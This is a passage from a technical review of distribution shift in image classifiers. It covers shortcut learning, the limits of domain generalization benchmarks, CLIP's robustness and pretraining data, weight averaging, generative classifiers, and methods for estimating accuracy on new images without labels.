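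There are some signs that the subsets have common content. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would. In the wildlife camera data, the chosen images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the rest included bobcats centred in the frame in daylight. Among the X-rays, 68% of the subset was labelled "Pleural Other", a category for less common conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% overall. That difference is statistically significant but far too small to identify the subset. Language models gave inconsistent descriptions, one of which suggested that the everyday photographs in VLCS included X-rays.

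There is therefore strong evidence that a rising line can hide many images on which models with better ID accuracy do worse, but weaker evidence that shortcuts are the reason. Salaudeen and colleagues are also more cautious in the abstract on the NeurIPS conference site, where they write that the positive correlation "can be" a result of pooling different images. In the other version, they write "is often".

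### Benchmarks that reward the shortcut

Training methods designed to avoid shortcuts mostly do not beat ordinary training on the standard benchmarks, though they should if shortcuts cause out-of-distribution failures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets, each with images from several sources. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the special methods on these datasets.

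Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute this to the benchmarks. In the stain example, suppose a network that uses only the stain scores 97% at the training hospitals and 96% at the test hospital, while one that uses only cell shape scores 95% at both. On a plot of test-hospital accuracy against training-hospital accuracy, models that mix the two cues fall on a rising line between these points. The benchmark ranks the stain network first, and a method that removed the stain shortcut would lower the score. At another hospital, where the stain gives the right label for only half of the patches, the cell-shape network would score higher.

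A benchmark can test whether a classifier relies on a shortcut only if doing so lowers accuracy on the benchmark's OOD images. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, says this requires the link between the misleading cue and the label to be reversed or sufficiently weakened. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues show that under their version of the conditions, ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most leading benchmarks have one, so by this argument they are unsuitable for testing robustness to shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) summarises the team's advice to prefer benchmarks without this correlation, avoid averaging results over datasets, and consider other ways of choosing models when the evaluation does not reflect the intended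 use.

A benchmark whose results fall on a line can still be useful. If the stain indicates the correct label for 96% of patches wherever a hospital group will use the software, the network that relies on it is the more accurate choice, and the benchmark correctly ranks it first. A benchmark without a line is not necessarily a good test of shortcuts, because small test sets, inconsistent labels and differences between random seeds can also scatter the points.

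*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers another reason the special methods gain so little on DomainBed, though not as a direct reply. In its analysis, methods can more easily remove a shortcut that is simple and changes strongly between sources, such as the colour of a digit. The shifts in DomainBed are subtle and involve many features at once, so shortcuts may do harm there that current methods can't undo.

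The amount of training data can matter a lot even when the shortcut is as simple as the colour of handwritten digits. In one experiment with 500 training images, ordinary training reached 69.0% OOD accuracy, a method that discourages the use of colour reached 74.5%, and a network that saw only grey digits reached 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90.0%, 91.5% and 93.0%. On the smaller set, the method that discourages colour closed less than half of the gap between ordinary training and the grey-digit network, so its small advantage did not mean that the shortcut was harmless. Researchers could measure this because they knew that colour was the shortcut and could remove it from the images. Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in tissue slides and X-rays, so it is hard to tell whether a benchmark contains no harmful ones or the methods have failed to remove them.

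## How training data and pretraining change the gap

Changing the training data has moved classifiers off the line relating ID and OOD accuracy more often than changing the training method has. The extra data usually comes from pretraining. Developers use the pretrained network as it is or fine-tune it (train it further on images for their own task).

Pretraining does not always change the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that fine-tuning networks pretrained on ImageNet gave higher ID and OOD accuracy than training from scratch. On CIFAR-10 and the FMoW satellite images, the fine-tuned networks stayed on the same line as the networks trained from scratch, so their OOD accuracy was what their ID accuracy predicted. On the iWildCam wildlife photographs, the fine-tuned networks followed a separate line.

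Miller and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that the networks learned from ImageNet to recognise animals from angles that the iWildCam training cameras rarely cover. Satellite images are all taken from directly overhead, so that skill would not help there. The idea fits their theory of the line, which assumes that a classifier's weights are unrelated to the direction of the shift. Pretraining can break that assumption because its data can contain information about the shift's direction.

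### CLIP and the search for a cause

The best-known models above the line are the CLIP models, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training them on 400 million captioned images. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training uses a contrastive loss, which is low when each image's embedding is similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. CLIP can then classify images without fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, and CLIP picks the class whose caption embedding is most similar to the image's.

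Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, but CLIP loses about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes of this difference.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Earlier studies trained on random subsets | None |
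| Captions in training | CLIP and an ordinary classifier, trained on the same 463,622 ImageNet images | None |
| Wording of captions at test time | Over 100 experiments with different captions | No more than mixing in random guesses |
| Contrastive loss | Other contrastive methods, trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
| Choice of image collection | Models trained on Flickr photographs instead of ImageNet | Large |

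The last test used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. Fang and colleagues pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, with similar effective robustness. Captions therefore seem to help mainly by letting developers use varied, unlabelled images.

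The experiments show that the image collection matters, but they don't show which of its properties matters. Fang and colleagues attribute the effect to the collection's diversity. The collection may also have contained images like those in the test sets.

### How much depends on having seen sketches

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP does well on new sources because its training data contains close copies of the test images. They used LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each picture in ImageNet-Sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the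 sketches, down from 50.2%. The trend among models trained on ImageNet predicts only about 14% at the same ImageNet accuracy, so close copies explained little of CLIP's advantage.

The earlier study's filter removed a sketch of a dog if it resembled a test image, but left millions of other sketches, paintings and cartoons. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, a team that included some of the same researchers, removed these too in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate natural photographs from renditions. They found that at least 6.4% of the earlier study's filtered data, more than 10 million images, were still renditions.

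They then trained CLIP models on 57 million images each. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mostly natural photographs and seven sets of mostly renditions.

| Training images | Natural photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

The middle row is the most informative because the filter for natural photographs also discards many ambiguous images, so the first and last models differ in more than renditions. Adding renditions back to the filtered set restored nearly all the lost accuracy, which is strong evidence that their absence caused the loss. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images.

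CLIP kept some of its effective robustness when trained without renditions. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs, the model trained only on natural photographs was about as far above the ImageNet line as models trained on unfiltered LAION data.

Some of what a model learns from one image style transfers to others. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on datasets of similar size with controlled mixtures of styles, then tested them on sketches of the same group of classes.

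| Training images | Accuracy on the sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only natural photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Same, plus sketches of other classes that were possible answers in the test | 28.1% |
| Same, plus sketches of classes that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

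Training on other styles closed about two fifths of the gap between the first and last rows. Adding sketches of some classes slightly lowered accuracy on the rest, possibly because the model learned that a sketch probably shows one of the classes sketched in training. The fourth row supports this explanation, because such a shortcut does no harm when those classes are not among the options. The benefit of varied styles did not extend to Quickdraw, a set of very rough drawings.

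Kempf and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers also became more robust when trained on more varied images, but CLIP stayed ahead of them. Language may therefore play a small role in CLIP's robustness, contrary to what Fang and colleagues concluded.

### Choosing an ID test set for a web-trained model

Effective robustness compares a model's out-of-distribution accuracy with the accuracy predicted from its in-distribution score, so it depends on which test set counts as in-distribution. ImageNet's test images are in-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet but not for CLIP. CLIP's ImageNet score may therefore understate its general ability, which would make its out-of-distribution accuracy look surprisingly high.

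Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of in-distribution test set can reverse which models look more robust. They plotted ImageNet-V2 accuracy for models trained on ImageNet and CLIP models trained on YFCC. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test set, but the ImageNet models did when the test set was held-out YFCC images.

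Suppose an ImageNet model scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% on YFCC, a YFCC model scores the reverse, and both score 58.4% on a new test set. The YFCC model looks more robust if ImageNet accuracy is the baseline, because it matches the ImageNet model on the new images despite starting 20 points lower, and the ImageNet model looks more robust for the same reason if YFCC accuracy is the baseline.

Shi and colleagues propose predicting OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once:

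logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = w₁ × logit(ID accuracy 1) + w₂ × logit(ID accuracy 2) + b

They fit w₁, w₂ and b to many models, including some trained on mixtures of the two datasets. Effective robustness is the measured OOD accuracy minus the predicted accuracy. If w₁ = w₂ = 0.4 and b = 0 in the example, the prediction is 58.4% for both models, so neither is more robust.

In a comparison of models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adding a second in-distribution test set reduced the ImageNet models' average effective robustness on CIFAR-10.2 from 3.9 points to 0.6 and raised the fit's R² from 0.981 to 0.996. Shi and colleagues report that the apparent gains of CLIP-like models also shrink with this change.

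The method needs a labelled test set from each training distribution. Shi and colleagues labelled YFCC and LAION images by matching captions to class names, which is error-prone. Outsiders cannot draw a test set from OpenAI's training data because it is private. The correction also changes only how we explain a model's OOD accuracy. A developer choosing between two trained models for a new source still wants the one that scores higher there, whether its advantage comes from robustness or from having seen similar images.

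### Test images in the pretraining data

Web collections can also contain the test images themselves. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) searched LAION for images from common benchmarks by comparing CLIP embeddings, and found matches for 4.64% of the test images in ImageNet and 10.67% of those in OpenImages, another large photograph collection. The true shares are probably higher, because the matching threshold was strict. In a trial, it detected only 16% of copies that had been deliberately cropped, rotated or recoloured.

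An open version of CLIP, trained on LAION, had a zero-shot accuracy of 54.2% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Its accuracy was 67.7% on the 2,281 images with a near-identical match in LAION and 53.5% on the rest. Removing the matched images therefore lowered the overall score only slightly, because they made up 4.6% of the set.

Ramos and colleagues attribute the 14-point difference to memorisation, but the comparison does not prove it. As with the duplicated brain scans, the matched images may be easier to classify. For instance, a picture that appears in several places online may be a clear product photograph. Accuracy was also lower on the 271 images with an identical match (60.2%) than on those with a near-identical one. Memorisation alone should produce the opposite result, although an estimate from 271 images is imprecise. Retraining CLIP without the matches would be a better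 test.

Duplicates can also lower a score. Ramos and colleagues found 778 ImageNet validation images with an identical copy in ImageNet's own training set under a different label. A ResNet-50 labelled only 29% of these correctly, compared with 80% of all validation images. This suggests that it often repeated the label it had learned from the training copy. Some of these images may also fit both labels.

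### Measurements from 2026

Recent tests still show a gap for CLIP. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an older CLIP model, ViT-B/16, scored 66.7% on ImageNet and 60.9% on ImageNet-V2. The two-network line worked out earlier predicts about 54% on ImageNet-V2 at that ImageNet accuracy, nearly 7 points lower. The same model averaged 25.5% on ImageNet-C's damaged images.

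Huang and colleagues also compared more than 20 methods of test-time adaptation, which adjust a model or its predictions using unlabelled test images. The best method for new photographs and renditions raised average accuracy on four shifted test sets from 57.2% to 63.0%. It also raised ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 70.3%, so the difference shrank only from 9.5 to 7.3 points. Two of the four sets have only 200 classes, so this difference is not purely an OOD gap. No method was best for every kind of shift, and two that helped on the four sets fell below 5% accuracy on ImageNet-C.

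*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from the CLIP and DINOv2 families with nine kinds of image edit, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes. The edits often changed the embeddings substantially, and one type of blur reduced zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4%. The ImageNet studies showed that such tests are a poor guide to accuracy on new photographs.

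PE-518, one of the fake-image detectors described earlier, is built on the more recent Perception Encoder. It did well on earlier benchmarks but missed most of the fakes that had circulated online. Detecting fakes may be an unusually hard test, but the result shows that a strong pretrained encoder does not guarantee a small gap.

### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Fine-tuning usually makes a pretrained model more accurate on the new task but can remove its effective robustness. Fang and colleagues cite work by Andreassen and others showing that effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning.

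Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, restricting their predictions to the CIFAR-10 classes. These networks had more similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its replication CIFAR-10.2 than ordinary CIFAR-10 models did. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-pretrained networks showed the same relationship between the two accuracies as ordinary models. A likely reason is that fine-tuning teaches networks to use any cue that works on the task's training images, including cues that fail on other images.

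*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simple remedy called WiSE-FT, which averages each weight before and after fine-tuning:

averaged weight = (1 − α) × original weight + α × fine-tuned weight

WiSE-FT averages the weights of a pretrained model before and after fine-tuning. The developer chooses α, the fine-tuned model's share of the average, between 0 and 1. On five shifted versions of ImageNet, WiSE-FT raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and it raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points.

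A linear example shows why averaging can help. Suppose a classifier takes a weighted sum of two cues, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. In images from a new source, the second cue is centred on 0 for both classes, so it carries no information. The pretrained classifier uses only the first cue, and fine-tuning teaches it to weight both equally.

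| Classifier | Weights on the two cues | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1, 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 1, 1 | 92.1% | 76.0% |
| Average of the two (α = 0.5) | 1, 0.5 | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Averaging lowers ID accuracy by 1.1 points and recovers 5.4 of the 8.1 points of OOD accuracy lost in fine-tuning. ID accuracy changes slowly near its maximum, so the classifier can rely less on the second cue without losing much ID accuracy. Real networks are not linear, and averaging the weights of two networks trained from different starting weights usually produces a network that performs poorly. WiSE-FT averages two versions of the same network, before and after fine-tuning, and these averages tend to work well.

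### Training methods since DomainBed

On DomainBed, specialised methods for avoiding shortcuts rarely beat carefully tuned ordinary training. A more recent comparison, by Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, gives a similar picture on other datasets. It tested three special methods without telling them what the shortcut was:

- Learning from Failure trains one network to rely on shortcuts, then has a second network concentrate on the images the first gets wrong.
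- Just Train Twice trains a network, finds the training images with high error, and trains again with more copies of them.
- DFR retrains a network on balanced data. Without labels for the shortcut, it could balance only the classes.

Across four image datasets, these three methods had higher out-of-distribution or worst-group accuracy than ordinary training in 4 of 12 comparisons, lower in 7, and the same in 1. The largest gain was 18.4 points, for DFR on a dataset of celebrity faces. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, the other two methods were each about 12 points less accurate than ordinary training. A developer who did not know the shortcut could not have safely chosen any of them.

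### Generative classifiers

Li and colleagues proposed a different approach. An ordinary classifier learns P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier learns P(X|Y), how likely the image is given each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(Y|X) ∝ P(X|Y) × P(Y)

For images, they used diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. Such a network learns to remove noise from images of a given class. To classify a picture:

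1. Add random noise to it.
2. For each class, have the network predict the noise on the assumption that the picture belongs to that class.
3. Repeat with other samples of noise and average the errors.
4. Choose the class with the smallest average error.

An ordinary classifier can stop learning once a shortcut, such as the background behind a bird, explains most of its training labels, whereas a generative classifier has to model the whole image, so it keeps learning about the bird as well.

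The table compares the two approaches on networks trained from scratch. The OOD columns give accuracy on the new hospital for Camelyon17, on the worst-performing region in later years for FMoW, and on the worst-performing group for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary, ID | Ordinary, OOD | Generative, ID | Generative, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
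| CelebA, celebrity faces | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |

The generative classifiers had higher OOD accuracy on all four datasets, but they did not always show effective robustness. On Waterbirds and FMoW, they lay on the same line as ordinary classifiers, so their OOD gains were what their higher ID accuracy predicted. On CelebA, they did better on the worst group than ordinary classifiers with the same ID accuracy. Camelyon17 may show the same pattern, but OOD accuracy there varies so much between training runs that the evidence is weak.

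The diffusion models had 395 million weights, compared with 26 million in a ResNet-50. Size alone probably doesn't explain the results, since larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. However, even the largest ResNet was much smaller than the diffusion models.

Generative classifiers can still rely on shortcuts. Li and colleagues simulated data with a true cue and a misleading one. When the true cue was very consistent, a simple generative classifier barely used the misleading cue. When they made the true cue noisier, the generative classifier did worse than an ordinary one on both ID and OOD data. In the earlier two-cue example, a perfect generative classifier would calculate the same probabilities as a perfect ordinary one, so it would also use the hospital marker.

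The amount of computation is another obstacle. The network has to process several noisy copies of each picture for every possible class, so a task with 1,000 classes requires thousands of passes per picture, while an ordinary classifier requires one.

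## Estimating accuracy on new images without labels

No training method reliably closes the OOD gap, so developers still need to know how accurate a classifier will be on images from a new source. A hospital, for example, can usually supply X-rays far more easily than correct labels for them. Label-free accuracy estimation predicts a classifier's OOD accuracy using unlabelled images from the new source and labelled images from the original one.

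### Why unlabelled images are not enough

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proved that no method can reliably estimate accuracy on unlabeled images for every possible shift. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 new X-rays. All the labels could be correct, or 300 could be wrong, making its accuracy 70%. The developer would have the same training data, new images and predictions in both cases, so any method would give the same estimate, which would be wrong by at least 15 percentage points in one of them.

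More generally, the available data determine the accuracy of every classifier only if they determine P(Y|X) for the new images. If two versions of P(Y|X) both fit the data, some classifier's accuracy differs between them.

An assumption about how the data shifted can make it possible to calculate accuracy without labels, but different assumptions give different answers. Suppose half the patients in the training data are ill, and cloudy lungs appear in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. A classifier that labels patients as ill exactly when their lungs are cloudy has an in-distribution accuracy of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%. At a new hospital, 36% of X-rays show cloudy lungs.

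- **Under label shift**, the lungs of ill and healthy patients look as they did in training, and only the share of ill patients changes. That share must be 10%, because 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%. The classifier's accuracy is then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%.
- **Under covariate shift**, cloudy lungs mean the same as before. In training, 75% of patients with cloudy lungs were ill and 87.5% of those with clear lungs were healthy. The accuracy is then 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%.

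The unlabelled X-rays fit both explanations equally well. The covariate shift assumption helps only if the training data include images like the new ones, because otherwise P(Y|X) for the new images remains unknown.

Every method below therefore depends on some assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that a developer who trusts a method because it worked on past benchmarks is assuming that the conditions that made it work will hold again, though often nobody knows exactly what those conditions were.

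### Average confidence and difference of confidences

The simplest methods use the classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any class. The network produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Average confidence estimates accuracy as the classifier's mean confidence over the new images. The estimate is exactly right if the classifier is calibrated on those images, meaning that it is correct on 80% of the images it gives 80% confidence, and likewise at other levels. Developers can improve calibration on the original source by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number chosen on labelled validation images. But a network calibrated on one source is often overconfident on another, which makes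 the estimate too high.

Difference of confidences (DoC) tries to correct for this. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, write it as

estimated accuracy = validation accuracy − (average confidence on validation images − average confidence on new images)

Suppose a classifier has 92% accuracy and 95% average confidence on validation images from the original source, and its average confidence drops to 86% on new images. Using average confidence as the estimate of accuracy on the new images gives 86%. Difference of confidences (DoC) gives 92 − (95 − 86) = 83%, because it assumes that the classifier is still overconfident by 3 points. If the classifier is overconfident by more than 3 points on the new images, both estimates are too high.

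### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts low-confidence images instead of averaging confidence scores. Suppose the same classifier makes 80 errors on 1,000 validation images.

1. The developer chooses a confidence threshold that exactly 80 of the validation images fall below.
2. The developer applies the same threshold to 1,000 new images and finds that 230 fall below it.
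3. The estimated error rate is 23%, so the estimated accuracy is 77%.

The 80 images below the threshold don't have to be the 80 that the classifier gets wrong. If only 50 of them are errors, the other 30 errors are above the threshold, and they cancel out the 30 correct images below it. ATC assumes that on the new images, too, the number of errors above the threshold will equal the number of correct images below it. If 150 of the 230 new images below the threshold are errors and 80 are correct, the estimate is right only if there are also 80 errors above it. If there are 200, the classifier makes 350 errors, and its accuracy is 65% instead of the estimated 77%.

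A variant of ATC replaces the highest probability with negative entropy, which depends on how the probability is spread over all the classes. Two images whose highest probability is 60% then get different scores if one has a single plausible alternative and the other has many.

### Confident errors from a shortcut

A classifier that relies on a shortcut is likely to make errors with confidence above ATC's threshold. Garg and colleagues analysed a simplified model with a shortcut and found that ATC works under some shifts and overestimates accuracy under others.

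The earlier two-cue example shows how large the overestimate can be. On the training distribution, the classifier was 99% accurate and its probabilities were perfectly calibrated. At a new hospital where every X-ray carried the marker associated with disease, it labelled every patient ill, with 99.7% confidence if they had the medical sign and 96.1% if they did not. If half the patients there were ill, its accuracy was 50%.

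Half of these patients have the sign, so average confidence and DoC both estimate an accuracy of 97.9%. ATC's threshold must put 1% of validation images below it. The cues conflict in 20.6% of validation images, and these all have a confidence of 96.1%, so ATC must choose about one in 21 of them at random to place below the threshold. At the new hospital, 50% of images have that confidence, so ATC counts 2.4% of all images there as errors and estimates an accuracy of 97.6%.

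All three estimates are therefore nearly 48 points too high. The classifier's confidence fell slightly, but it mostly reflects how reliable the marker was in training, so the classifier's probabilities don't show that the marker has stopped working.

### Optimal transport and the spread of predictions

The classifier gives every patient at this hospital the same label, which is a warning sign. Confidence optimal transport, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2023, can detect such a change in the predictions. It assigns labels to the images so that the class shares match a reference, usually the shares in the training data. Each assignment carries a penalty of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to that class, and the estimated error rate is the lowest possible average penalty.

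In the example, the method must assign half of the images to "healthy", although the classifier classifies every patient as ill. The total cost is lowest when that half consists of the images without the medical sign, each with a cost of 0.961. The rest are assigned to "ill", each with a cost of 0.003. The average cost is 0.482, so the estimated accuracy is 51.8%, close to the true 50%.

If the most likely labels already have the right class shares, the estimate equals average confidence. Otherwise it is lower, because some images must take a less likely label. A variant, COTT, applies a threshold to the costs, much as ATC does to confidence.

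Optimal transport assumes that the classes are about as common at the new source as in the reference. Suppose only 10% of patients at the new hospital are ill, and the classifier labels everyone as ill. Its accuracy is 10%, but optimal transport gives an estimate of 50.9%. The estimate can also be too low, as when half the training patients were ill and the classifier correctly labels nearly everyone at a screening clinic as healthy.

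Deng and colleagues study other measures that combine confidence with what they call dispersity, the spread of predictions over the classes. One is the nuclear norm. It arranges the predicted probabilities in a table P with one row per image and one column per class, and adds up the table's singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in different directions. For n images and k classes, the score is

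nuclear norm score = (sum of the singular values of P) / √(min(n, k) × n)

With two classes, the score is 1 if the classifier is certain about every image and assigns half of the images to each class. It is 0.71 if the classifier is certain but gives every image the same label, and 0.5 if it gives every image a probability of 50% for each class. Average confidence is 100% in the first two cases.

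The nuclear norm tends to rise with accuracy, but to estimate accuracy from it, a developer needs labelled test sets from several sources. The relation between the norm and accuracy must also hold for the new source. Deng and colleagues find that the norm still works under moderate class imbalance, but measures of this kind can fail when the imbalance is severe.

### Disagreement between two training runs

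Another group of methods compares several networks. If two networks disagree about an image, at least one is wrong, and counting disagreements requires no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which the disagreement rate between two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds closely tracked their error rate on ID images.

This equality depends on calibration across training runs. Consider a group of images that 90% of runs label "dog" and 10% label "wolf". The runs are calibrated as a group if 90% of these images really show dogs and 10% show wolves. A randomly chosen run is then right with probability

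0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

The probability that two randomly chosen runs agree, with both choosing "dog" or both choosing "wolf", is also 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The disagreement rate and the error rate are both 18% because the true label is, in effect, the prediction of one more run.

Suppose that at a new source, runs still split 90 to 10 in favor of "dog" on a group of images, but only 60% of the images show dogs. Two runs still agree 82% of the time, but the accuracy of a single run is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%. The error rate estimated from disagreement would be 18%, while the actual error rate is 42%.

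In the extreme case, every run learns the same shortcut, which may well happen when the runs differ only in their random seeds. If they all follow the hospital marker, they label every new patient as ill. They never disagree, so the estimated accuracy is 100%.

### Agreement on the line

Baek and colleagues found a way to use agreement without requiring it to equal accuracy. They measured how often pairs of networks give the same prediction on ID images and on new images, and applied the probit transform to both rates. When the networks' accuracy on new images fell on a line against their ID accuracy, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. They call this "agreement on the line".

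Drawing the accuracy line takes labels from the new source, but drawing the agreement line does not. The simpler of their two methods, ALine-S, uses the second line in place of the first:

1. Take several networks trained on the same source and measure each one's ID accuracy on labelled images.
2. For each pair, measure agreement on the ID images and on the unlabelled new images.
3. Apply the probit transform to the agreement rates and fit a line, which gives a slope a and an intercept b.
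4. Calculate the probit of each network's OOD accuracy as a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b.

For 50 ImageNet networks tested on ImageNet-V2, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A pair that agrees on 90% of the original images and 83.4% of the new ones lies on this line. ResNet-152, from the earlier worked example, has an ID accuracy of 78.3%, which is a probit of 0.782. The agreement line gives

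0.972 × 0.782 − 0.274 = 0.486

which converts to an accuracy of 68.7%. The measured accuracy was 67.0%, so the estimate is 1.7 points too high, although it used no labels from ImageNet-V2. The accuracy line that Baek and colleagues fitted with labels had a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, and gives 66.7%.

Their second method, ALine-D, also uses how often the network in question agrees with each of the others. For any pair of networks, the average of their two OOD probits should be

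Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a × (average of their ID accuracy probits − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement))

Suppose two networks have ID accuracies of 90% and 85%, agree on 88% of ID images and 80% of new images, and the slope is 0.95. The formula gives 0.842 + 0.95 × (1.159 − 1.175) = 0.826. If the networks were equally accurate on the new images, each would be 79.6% accurate. A single pair gives only the average, but three networks form three pairs, enough to solve for each network's accuracy. With more networks, the method finds the accuracies that best fit all the pairs.

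Developers who have only one network can save copies of it during training and compare the copies' predictions. Baek and colleagues found that this worked on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, though slightly less well than using independently trained networks.

The pattern does not follow from the calibration argument, because it also holds for networks whose agreement does not equal their accuracy, including networks with different designs and copies from one training run. It also seems specific to neural networks. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same accuracy line as neural networks, but their agreement followed a different line. Baek and colleagues do not explain why neural networks show this pattern.

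A developer can check without labels whether agreement between models follows a line. On Camelyon17, where accuracy does not follow a line, the R² for agreement was only 0.226, which was a correct sign that the estimates might be poor. No confidence method has a comparable check.

Even when the check passes, the two lines can differ. On CIFAR-10.2, the fit was almost perfect for both agreement (R² of 0.996) and accuracy (0.999), but the agreement line had a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226, compared with 0.768 and −0.287 for the accuracy line. For a network with 95% ID accuracy, the agreement line predicts 87.6% on the new images and the accuracy line 83.6%. A developer without labels could fit only the agreement line and could not tell from its close fit that the estimate was too high.

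The two-worlds argument also applies here, because changing the true labels of the new images changes every network's accuracy but not how often the networks agree. Agreement on the line has held on many benchmarks, but nothing guarantees that it will hold on images from a new hospital.

### Error bounds from a critic

For a medical classifier, a cautious lower limit on accuracy may be more useful than a best guess. The method of Rosenfeld and Garg, Dis², aims to provide one. It trains a second classifier, called the critic, to agree with the original classifier on the old images and disagree with it on the new ones. The disagreement discrepancy between classifier h and critic h′ is

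Δ(h, h′) = disagreement on new images − disagreement on old images

The true labels can take the critic's place in this formula. Disagreement with the true labels is simply error, so

OOD error = ID error + Δ(h, true labels)

Calculating the last term requires labels. The method's main assumption is that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true labels' discrepancy. If it is, using the critic's discrepancy instead gives an upper bound on the error. The assumption is plausible because the critic is trained to make the discrepancy large, whereas nobody chose the true labels to make this classifier fail.

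The full bound adds an allowance for random error. With n_S old images, n_T new ones and a chosen failure probability δ, it is

OOD error ≤ ID error + Δ(h, h′) + √((n_S + 4n_T) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_S × n_T))

Suppose a classifier has an ID error of 8%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of old images and 25% of new ones. The discrepancy is 22 points. With 5,000 images from each source and δ = 0.01, the allowance is 4.8 points. The error on new images is at most 8 + 22 + 4.8 = 34.8%, so the accuracy is at least 65.2%. With only 68 new images, the size of the smallest test sets in the study, the allowance would be about 19 points.

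A sufficiently flexible critic could distinguish old images from new ones, agree with the classifier on every old image and disagree on every new one. The bound would then be useless because it would allow 0% accuracy, so Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the critic to a linear function of the classifier's internal features or of its logits. The logits give a tighter bound but make the critic more likely to miss a large discrepancy. The HΔH-divergence gives a looser bound than Dis² because it uses the worst disagreement between any two classifiers of a given type, while Dis² uses only disagreement with the classifier under test.

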